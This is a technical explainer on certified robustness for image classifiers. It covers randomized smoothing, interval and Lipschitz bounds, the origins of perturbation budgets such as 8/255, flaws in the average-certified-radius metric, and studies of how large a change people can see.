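# Choosing the certified radius: perceptual budgets and invariance-based adversarial examples

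## What a certified radius promises and what it assumes

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Researchers developed these proofs in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Many early defences failed once someone searched harder for an attack, so a proof that covers every small change is appealing. But someone has to choose the distance that counts as small, and the proof is useful only if no change within that distance alters the correct answer.

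An image classifier is a function f that computes a score for each label on a fixed list from an image's pixel values and returns the label with the highest score. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the CIFAR-10 test set, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An alteration δ is a list of 3,072 changes, and a norm gives that list a length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The norm ball around an image x contains every input whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. An L∞ ball is a box, in which every pixel value can move by up to ε at the same time. In an L2 ball, a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld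 and Kolter (2019) give examples of what an L2 budget of 1.0 allows: changing one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

### Certificates and attacks

A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. The certified radius is the distance for which a method has found such a proof, and it varies from image to image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) treats the certificate as a yes-or-no test that is sound but not complete. A yes guarantees that the prediction is constant throughout the ball, while a no may mean only that the method was too weak to find a proof. In the paper's account, the defender sees only the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered, and so centers the ball on that image. If the attacker moved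 the original by no more than r, the original lies inside the ball, and the model's prediction is the one it would have given for the original.

The usual summary over a test set is certified accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report 92.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their largest model, 81.7% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, and 55.8% at 108/255. The definition requires correct classification because a certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest change of prediction, whether or not the original prediction is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a classifier that returns the same class, with the same 0.75 probability, for every input. Every input would get a certificate, but with ten equally common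 classes, nine out of ten certified predictions would be wrong. An image that an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class can also have a certificate.

Testers can also estimate robust accuracy by running an attack on each test image and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which changes the image in repeated small steps that raise the model's error and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that such attacks are heuristic and can miss an adversarial input that exists. The attack figure is therefore an upper bound on the share of inputs that are truly robust, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. Similarly, adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered within a budget to make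 the model fail, minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training typically minimises an upper bound, according to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

A single counterexample inside its radius refutes a certificate, whereas one more adversarial image does not refute a reported robust accuracy of 90%, because that figure already allows for failures. Jung and Szyller (2026) draw this contrast in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* when they ask what evidence can challenge a defence.

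### Bounding the outputs over a whole ball

One way to get a proof is to bound the network's outputs over the entire ball. The simplest such method, interval bound propagation, starts with an interval from x − ε to x + ε for every pixel value x. At each layer, it computes the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, given the intervals of the previous layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. After the last layer, the method subtracts the highest possible score of each rival class from the lowest possible score of the predicted class. If every difference is above zero, no point in the ball can change the prediction.

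The intervals are safe but wide, because the arithmetic ignores that many units depend on the same pixels. For example, a unit that computes a − a always outputs zero, but when a is between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval rule returns −0.2 to 0.2. This slack builds up with depth, so a robust prediction can fail the test. Exact verification avoids the slack but is NP-hard, so in practice its running time can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Current tools combine the two approaches by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest in which such tools compete on speed and scale with the same hardware and file formats. Kaulen and colleagues note that hard instances often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. Certified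 training makes networks easier to verify but usually reduces their ordinary accuracy somewhat.

Another bound takes less computation and uses a Lipschitz constant K, a cap on how much the output can change per unit of distance in the input. If the sign of a single score decides between two classes, a score of size m cannot reach zero within a distance of m/K, so m/K is a certified radius. With more classes, one repeats this for each rival class and keeps the smallest result. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is often so large that the radius is almost zero. Hu and colleagues avoid this by building every layer so that it cannot increase distances. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their model with two billion parameters reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, and a version trained for larger radii reaches 22.4% at 1.0.

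All these proofs treat a network as a mathematical object, but a computer runs it with rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. A developer is unlikely to train such a network by accident, but a buyer who gets a model and its certificate from a stranger has some reason to worry.

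### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. Take any base classifier f, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of x, classify the noisy copy, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f picks most often. Suppose the winning class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer then stays fixed for every alteration with an L2 length below

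R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Giving p_B its worst possible value, 1 − p_A, simplifies this to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16.

An alteration δ shifts the noisy copies of the input by ‖δ‖. Since the proof assumes nothing about f except p_A, it has to allow for the worst f consistent with that value, which divides the space in two with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that f, the winning class keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the worked case, this probability falls from 0.99 at the centre to 0.63 at a distance of 1.0 and to one half at 1.16, where the guarantee ends. No larger radius can be proved from the class probabilities alone. A particular network may still be far more robust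 than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that never changes its answer at any distance, although the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the true radius from the computed one, which is a lower bound on it.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit with at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. For that limit to reach 0.99, roughly 99,100 of the copies must be assigned to the winning class. Even if all of them are, the limit is only about 0.99993, which caps the radius near 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Because of this cap, their certified accuracy on ImageNet with σ = 0.5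 is zero at radius 2.0, after falling from 57% at radius zero to 37% at 1.0 and 29% at 1.5. More noise raises the cap but lowers accuracy at small radii.

A smoothing certificate has a stated error rate and applies only to the smoothed classifier g. Running only the base classifier f can save a lot of time, but a system that does so has no certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 network passes per ImageNet image to reach 56.1% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.14. The Lipschitz-based network they cite for comparison, which has a different architecture, reached 35.0% with a single pass.

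### Units and norms

Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most researchers divide these values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1, and quote radii on that scale as fractions of 255. For example, a common L∞ budget is 8/255, which is about 0.0314, or eight grey levels. Many programs then standardise the image by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This division rescales every distance.

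This error can be large. For one comparison, Cohen and colleagues used networks that another team had trained on CIFAR-10 images with every channel divided by 0.225. One network had a training radius of 0.628. Multiplied by 0.225, that is 0.141 on the 0–1 scale, or 36/255, so a reader who assumed the published figure was already on that scale would overstate the radius more than fourfold. If the three channels have different divisors, a ball in standardised units is not a ball in the original units. For their main results, Cohen and colleagues added the noise first and standardised inside the network, which keeps σ and R on the 0–1 scale.

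Converting between norms takes one inequality. For an image with d pixel values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand limit is reached at a corner of the L∞ box, where every pixel value moves by the full budget. An L2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees robustness only up to an L∞ radius of r/√d.

| Image | d | L2 length at the corner of an L∞ ball of 8/255 | L∞ radius that an L2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees |
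|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.88 | 4.6/255 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 |

An L2 certificate of 0.5 on a small colour image thus falls well short of the usual L∞ budget. On a 224 × 224 image it does not even cover a change of one grey level in every pixel. Converting from L∞ to L2 loses even more. An L∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees only 0.0314 in L2, because an L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation in one pixel. Writing radii in different norms over the same denominator can therefore mislead. An L2 radius of 36/255 looks larger than an L∞ radius of 8/255, but on a CIFAR-10 image it guarantees only about 0.65/255 in L∞. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits earlier work with state-of-the-art L∞ guarantees obtained by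 converting the L2 guarantees of Gaussian smoothing.

### The correct answer comes from outside the proof

These calculations use the pixel values, the radius, and either the network's weights or its predictions on noisy copies of the image, but not what the image shows. Scrambling the labels of a test set would change the certified accuracy but leave every certified radius the same.

To discuss correct answers one needs a second function beside f. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume a labelling oracle O, which assigns to every possible input either its true label or a "garbage" mark ⊥ for inputs that show nothing on the list. In practice several people look at the image and their majority answer stands in for O. The class-changing distance of an image x with label y is then

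ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ },

the size of the smallest change that gives x a different valid label.

A sensitivity-based adversarial example, the familiar kind, is an input x* within ε of a correctly classified x for which f(x*) ≠ f(x). Counting this as a mistake requires assuming that O(x*) = O(x), meaning that no change within the budget alters the oracle label. Testers implicitly make this label-preservation assumption in standard measurements when they score every point in the ball against the label of its centre. Since ε*(x) is specific to each image, a single ε can satisfy the assumption for a whole test set only if it is below the smallest ε*(x) in the set. Even then the assumption can fail, because a smaller change might turn an image into garbage.

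An invariance-based adversarial example is the opposite failure. Tramèr and colleagues again start from a correctly classified x and set three conditions on x*:

1. f(x*) = f(x): the prediction has not moved.
2. O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥: the correct label has moved, to another valid label.
3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε: the change is within the budget.

In their opening illustration, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly robust model still classifies it as a 3. The third condition keeps the definition from becoming trivial. Without it, any ordinary 5 that the model misclassifies as a 3 would count as an altered version of every 3 in the dataset.

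Suppose that a model classifies x correctly as y, that a method has certified it at radius ε, and that ε*(x) ≤ ε. By the definition of ε*(x), some change Δ no longer than ε makes O(x + Δ) a different valid label y′. The certificate guarantees that f(x + Δ) = f(x) = y, so f is wrong at x + Δ and all three conditions hold. (The smoothing theorem covers only lengths strictly below R, so there ε*(x) must be strictly smaller than R.) An uncertified model might still be right at x + Δ, since its prediction could have changed along with the label. The certified model provably errs somewhere in the ball, yet certified accuracy at ε counts x as a success.

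Finding such an error doesn't require running the model. If someone with an image editor can turn a 3 into a 5 within the budget, and other people agree that it is a 5, then every model with a certificate for that 3 at that radius misclassifies the edited image. Tramèr and colleagues used hand-edited digits of this kind against a published certified model.

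## Where 8/255 and the other customary radii come from

Researchers justify a perturbation budget in one of three ways: people cannot notice so small a change, earlier papers used the same value, or existing methods can reach that value but not much more. Only the first relates to whether the correct label stays the same, and only indirectly, since a visible change can leave the label unchanged. Most values in use today are based on the other two reasons.

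### The first L∞ budgets

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) tentatively traces the L∞ budget to an argument about the precision of image files in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently when every pixel value differs by less than that. Yet many tiny changes can add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values and its weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by εmn. For a 224 × 224 colour image and an average weight size of 0.01, an ε of one grey level (1/255) shifts the sum by 5.9.

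"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used ε = 0.007 to attack GoogLeNet on an ImageNet photograph. The paper describes this as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. The figure is on the network's own scale. On the 0–1 scale, 0.007 would be almost two grey levels instead of one. The precision of 8-bit images is a good reason for a budget of about one grey level, but not for one of eight.

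For MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, they used 0.25 and gave a different reason. MNIST pixels are nearly binary, each standing for ink or no ink, so they argued that a classifier should handle changes within a range 0.5 wide. They added that "human observers can read such images without difficulty", but described no test. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 and gave no reason. Their preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 data a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this 0.1 is not on the 0–1 scale either.

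### How 8/255 became the default

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained networks for budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, and much later work copied both. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity" and called better notions of similarity an important direction for research, but gave no reason for either number. The MNIST budget equals 76.5 grey levels, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 one. It also exceeds the ±0.25 that the argument about ink was meant to cover.

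Such a budget is workable on MNIST because its pixels are nearly binary. If an image is purely black and white, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes any change smaller than 0.5. This doesn't work for photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their MNIST network classified 89.3% of test images correctly and their CIFAR-10 network 45.8%.

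Researchers adopted these budgets along with the networks trained for them. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack their models, and an attack on a network trained for 8/255 is hard to compare with earlier ones unless it also uses 8/255. By 2021, testing new L∞ attacks on these networks and those of one other team had become common practice, according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues in *RobustBench*. Their project is a public leaderboard of models tested against attacks, and it set the budgets for all entries at L∞ 8/255 and L2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and L∞ 4/255 on ImageNet. They took these thresholds from the literature. They believed earlier researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same, but Mądry and colleagues had not reported checking this for 8/255.

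No single paper clearly introduced the ImageNet value. *RobustBench* made it standard, but earlier work used a wide range of budgets. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites experiments with a one-step attack at budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. The error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% throughout, so attack success gave no clear reason to choose a particular budget.

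Galloway and colleagues grant that the field had few standards and that a single L∞ budget makes comparison convenient. They also warn that it rewards researchers for overfitting to one threat model, meaning one description of what an attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes a checklist advising researchers who propose new defences to think carefully about any norm bound and justify it. Goodfellow and Mądry are among the paper's co-authors.

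### The DEEPSEC dispute

In 2019 Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. They tested CIFAR-10 models at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, or about 26 and 51 grey levels, and went as high as 0.6 in some experiments. Nicholas Carlini, first author of the checklist, objected in an issue on the project's GitHub page, *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (26 February 2019). He wrote that the CIFAR-10 budgets were three and six times the usual size, and that people often struggle to classify images with noise of 0.1. He added that a budget of 0.6 was worse because it let an attacker turn any image solid grey.

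The owner of the DEEPSEC repository replied that the literature had no uniform standard, that budgets in related papers ranged from 0 to 32 grey levels, and that Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Carlini answered with the budgets of eight CIFAR-10 papers. Three used 8, one used 4 for its iterative attacks, one used 0.013 or 0.0085, and the others covered a range. One of these, *PixelDefend*, used 2, 8 and 16, and is an early example of the use of 2/255. The owner noted that Mądry and colleagues had also tested their network at budgets up to 30. Carlini agreed that such sweeps are useful, since accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows, but said that a single value should be representative. Carlini asked twice for a reason for 0.6, but the owner gave none in the thread.

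Nobody in the thread mentioned that Goodfellow and colleagues applied their 0.1 to preprocessed data, which made it a poor precedent for 0.1 on the 0–1 scale.

A budget of 0.6 is objectionable regardless of precedent, because even 0.5 lets an attacker set every pixel of every image to 0.5, which turns the whole test set into one uniform grey picture. A classifier that gives this picture a single label is right for at most 10% of the images if ten classes are equally common. Carlini, in *yet another broken defense*, used this limit to dismiss a claim of over 60% accuracy on MNIST at 0.5. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker can set each pixel anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to draw a low-contrast copy of any other image, as Carlini pointed out in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019).

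That argument does not extend to 0.1 or 0.2. The published critique states the right principle, that a distortion bound exists to ensure that the true label cannot change, but both sides argued mostly from custom. Carlini's evidence for 8 grey levels over 26 was a list of bounds other researchers had used, plus a remark about human difficulty that no measurement supported.

### The L2 radii

The L2 values have even less justification. Cohen and colleagues reported their ImageNet results at radii of 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, with certified accuracies of 49%, 37%, 19% and 12%. They gave no reason for choosing these radii, but they did include examples of what a change of length 1.0 can do, "to give a sense of scale".

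Larger images allow larger radii. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four, so the larger image can take four times as much noise before its content disappears. Similar arithmetic connects the two best-known L2 budgets, 3.0 on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A pattern enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 covers 49 times as many pixels and has seven times the L2 length, so a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet is comparable to 0.43 on CIFAR-10, slightly less than the leaderboard's 0.5.

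Another common L2 radius, 36/255, seems to have persisted from an old comparison. Cohen and colleagues converted this training radius from another team's standardised units. Hu and colleagues still used it in 2026, along with 108/255, which is three times as large.

| Budget | Early or standard-setting use | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ 0.25, MNIST | Goodfellow and colleagues | Pixels are nearly binary and people can read the result |
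| L∞ 0.3, MNIST | Mądry and colleagues | None given |
| L∞ 8/255, CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues | None given |
| L∞ 2/255, CIFAR-10 | *PixelDefend*, on Carlini's list | None in the list |
| L∞ 4/255, ImageNet | Croce and colleagues | Taken from the literature |
| L2 0.5, CIFAR-10 | Croce and colleagues | Taken from the literature |
| L2 0.5 to 3.0, ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | None given |

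### What methods can reach

Papers rarely give feasibility as a reason for choosing a radius, but their results suggest it matters. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an attempt to retrain the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, in which training failed above 0.3. In *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018), the original network, trained at 0.3, has an accuracy under projected gradient descent of 93.7% at 0.3 and 0.02% at 0.4. So 0.4, whose origin is otherwise unclear, was by then in use as a harder test for defences that claimed robustness beyond 0.3. That paper's own defence, added to the same network, kept 80.7% accuracy at 0.4 against the attacks tested.

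On CIFAR-10 the decline is more gradual. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained the same architecture at several L∞ budgets and attacked each version with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The entries are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

| Attack budget | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
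|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 71.2 |
| 4/255 | 62.1 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 66.2 |
| 8/255 | 22.1 | 41.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| 12/255 | 5.2 | 17.5 | 35.9 | 42.1 |

At 2/255, the best model classifies more than 80% of images correctly, which leaves little room to improve. At 12/255, every model fails on most images. At 8/255, defences help but have plenty of room to improve, which makes this budget convenient for a leaderboard regardless of what people see in the images. The best training budget in the table is usually larger than the attack budget, so a developer who wants robustness at 4/255 may do well to train at 8/255. The number in a model's description therefore need not be the radius its developer wanted to defend.

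Certificates cover smaller perturbations than the customary 8/255 in L∞. In 2026, Hu and colleagues certified 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at an L2 radius of 108/255, or 0.42, so their model's figure at 0.5 can't be higher. Dividing 0.42 by √3,072 gives a guaranteed L∞ radius of 1.95/255. At about that radius, the attacks of 2022 left 82.7% of images correctly classified. Part of the gap comes from the conversion between norms, and part from the fact that a failed attack doesn't prove that every attack would fail. Covering the L∞ ball of 8/255 in the same way would take an L2 radius of 1.74, about four times as large.

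The leaderboard doesn't settle such comparisons. Croce and colleagues list only attack results and exclude classifiers with a random component, so a smoothed classifier cannot appear beside the others at an L2 radius of 0.5.

### The cap set by sampling

The cap of about 3.8σ on smoothing certificates follows from a short calculation. Suppose that all n noisy copies of an image land in the winning class. If the true probability of that class were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. A tester who accepts a failure probability of α can rule out only those values of p for which pⁿ is less than α. The lower limit on p is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius that the test can certify is

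R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, this comes to 2.46σ for 1,000 copies, 3.20σ for 10,000, 3.81σ for 100,000 and 4.35σ for a million. Each tenfold increase in computation adds less than the one before, with the gain falling from 0.74σ to 0.54σ. Computing budgets have not grown much since 2019. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still gives 10,000 to 100,000 network passes per input as typical.

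Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more noise. For a radius of 3.0 with 100,000 noisy copies, σ must be at least 0.79, and Cohen and colleagues used 1.0. Their summary table wrongly lists the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 under a model with σ = 0.5. That radius is above the cap for σ = 0.5, so the figure must come from a model with a larger σ.

### How average certified radius rewards large radii

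Unlike certified accuracy at ε, average certified radius gives credit for robustness beyond ε. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Researchers adopted it around 2020 to summarise a smoothed classifier in one number. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 13 papers on general smoothing methods from 2020 to 2024. Ten customised the base model and claimed state-of-the-art results, and seven of those ten based the claim on this average alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

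They prove that a useless classifier can score as high as one likes. A constant classifier, like the one that Cullen and colleagues imagined, puts all n noisy copies of any image in the same class, so every image gets the maximum radius. If a share q of the test set belongs to the class, the average is

q · σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

As n grows, α^(1/n) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) grows without limit, so enough samples will take the average above any target M. But the growth is so slow that doubling the cap from 3.8σ to 7.6σ would take roughly 470 trillion samples of each image, so nobody will ever report an enormous average this way.

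But the bias already matters at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare this constant classifier with a far better one, using σ = 1 and a test set with two equally common classes. The better classifier puts 90% of the noisy copies of every image in the correct class, so it makes no mistakes after smoothing. With 50 copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius, 0.565 to 0.544. It falls behind with 100 copies, 0.750 to 0.756, but leads again with 200, 0.913 to 0.909, and stays ahead with larger samples. At the usual 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9, while the better classifier's cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

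The cause is the shape of Φ⁻¹. An image's p_A is the share of its noisy copies that the base classifier gets right. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the image's radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average radius as raising another image's p_A from 0 to 0.76. A small increase in p_A adds no radius below one half, and near the cap it adds more than 1,000 times as much as it does near one half.

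Training methods appear to have adapted to the average certified radius. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each image influenced the network's weights, and called an image easy if its p_A was above one half. Easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones in plain training with Gaussian noise, and 4.28 times in CAT-RS, the method with the highest average certified radius in the comparison. That average was 0.56 for plain training and 0.76 for CAT-RS. But all the newer methods they tested left more images with a p_A near zero than plain training did, and plain training had the highest ordinary accuracy.

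These measurements show a correlation, so the team also tried to produce the gains on purpose. They modified plain Gaussian training by discarding hard images partway through, sampling images with large radii more often, and searching for difficult noise to push the easy images' p_A even closer to 1. This gave the best average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at the time and a competitive one on ImageNet, which is strong evidence that the average can rise without robustness becoming broader. They note that a face-recognition system trained this way could have an excellent score and never learn some people's faces.

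They propose reporting the whole distribution of p_A over the test set instead of the average certified radius. Apart from sampling error, certified accuracy at any radius r is the share of images with a p_A of at least Φ(r/σ). For σ = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.84 at a radius of 0.5, 0.977 at 1.0 and 0.9987 at 1.5. The distribution also shows how many images the model cannot certify at any radius. It doesn't show whether a radius extends past the class-changing distance, but it removes the incentive to enlarge radii just to raise the average. The average gives a constant classifier a perfect score on the class it always predicts, even though that classifier is the most extreme overly robust model possible.

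### Classes that shrink under heavy noise

Increasing the noise to certify a larger radius reduces accuracy much faster for some classes than for others. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven noise levels and recorded the accuracy of the best and worst classes at each level. Four of the levels show this difference.

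| σ | Worst class, accuracy | Best class, accuracy | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The last column keeps rising because it excludes the images that the model no longer classifies correctly. The mean over all images is hardly a better warning, because it barely changes between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, while the worst class loses half its accuracy. At σ = 1.0, the classifier recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships. The mean radius of correctly classified images doesn't pass 1.74, the L2 radius needed to cover an L∞ ball of 8/255, until σ = 3.0, and by then the classifier gets most images wrong even in its best class.

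A class's decision region is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to it. Much of the noise added to an input near the edge of a bounded region lands outside, so smoothing can assign that input to a neighbouring class and shrink the region. With enough noise, the region vanishes. Suppose one of two classes on a line occupies only the interval from −a to a. Once σ exceeds about 1.48a, more than half the noisy copies of even the central point fall outside the interval, and the smoothed classifier never returns that class. In high dimensions, less noise per coordinate is enough, because Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d. A ball of radius a vanishes at a σ of roughly a/√d, and √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that bounded regions shrink in this way, and that some unbounded ones do too.

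Training on noisy images greatly reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. When the team smoothed CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5. The figures in the table come from networks trained with noise, and the accuracy gap between their classes still widens as σ grows. Someone who picks a large L2 radius for a smoothed classifier is therefore also choosing, usually without checking, which classes will lose accuracy.

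## Measuring how large a change people can see

One common reason for choosing a budget is that people cannot notice changes that small. A tester can check this by showing people altered and unaltered images, but the result depends heavily on the test. In recent studies, the share of images altered at 8/255 that viewers flagged ranged from 27% to more than 80%, partly because the researchers asked in different ways.

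### Two tests for two kinds of reviewer

In a side-by-side test, the viewer sees the original and the altered image together and says which one is altered. Guessing gives 50% correct, and accuracy rises towards 100% as the change grows. The visibility threshold is the size of change at which people do better than guessing, but with enough answers, even 51% correct can be distinguished from guessing. Testers therefore usually choose an accuracy level in advance, such as 75% correct, test several sizes of change, and fit a curve to the answers. The threshold is the size of change at which the curve reaches the chosen level.

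In a single-image test, the viewer sees one image and says whether it is altered. The share of altered images that viewers flag, the hit rate H, means little without the false-alarm rate F, the share of clean images that they also flag. Someone who calls every image altered has a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

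where Φ⁻¹ is the function from the smoothing formula. It is zero when viewers flag both kinds of image equally often. In the standard model, it does not depend on how willing they are to answer "altered". The same model predicts that these viewers would get a share Φ(d′/√2) of side-by-side choices right.

The side-by-side test is appropriate when an attacker must fool someone who has the original, such as a picture editor comparing a returned file with the one sent out, and the single-image test when the attacker must fool a content moderator, who sees only the upload. The editor can also subtract one file from the other in software, which reveals a change of even a single grey level, so a side-by-side threshold applies only to reviewers who rely on their eyes.

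The single-image test has a serious weakness as a check that labels stay the same. If an attacker neatly turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, a moderator sees an ordinary 5 and calls it clean. A viewer who also has the original sees the difference at once, but may not know which image was altered. It is better to mark the original, ask whether the second image is the same or different, and include some identical pairs to measure false alarms.

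### Three recent studies

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people recruited online 50 bird photographs each, one at a time. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used pairs of face photographs. Their method alters people's photos to make it hard for others to train an image generator on them. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that makes AI models describe a picture as if it showed something else. Their viewers judged 25 altered and 25 clean images, one at a time.

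| Study | Test | Viewers | Detected at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Single image | 330 people | More than half | More than 80% | Not tested | Plotted, no figure |
| Xu and colleagues | Side by side | 26 people | 35.0% | 60.8% | 88.3% | No identical pairs described |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single image | 10 groups | Not tested | 27.4% | 42% | 6.9% at 8/255, 2% at 16/255 |

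The units are clear in two of the studies. Redgrave and Czajka scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so their 8/255 is eight grey levels. Zhao and colleagues write their budgets as 8 and 16. These are also grey levels, because the root-mean-square changes they report for attacks at a budget of 8 reach 0.031 on the 0–1 scale, almost exactly 8/255.

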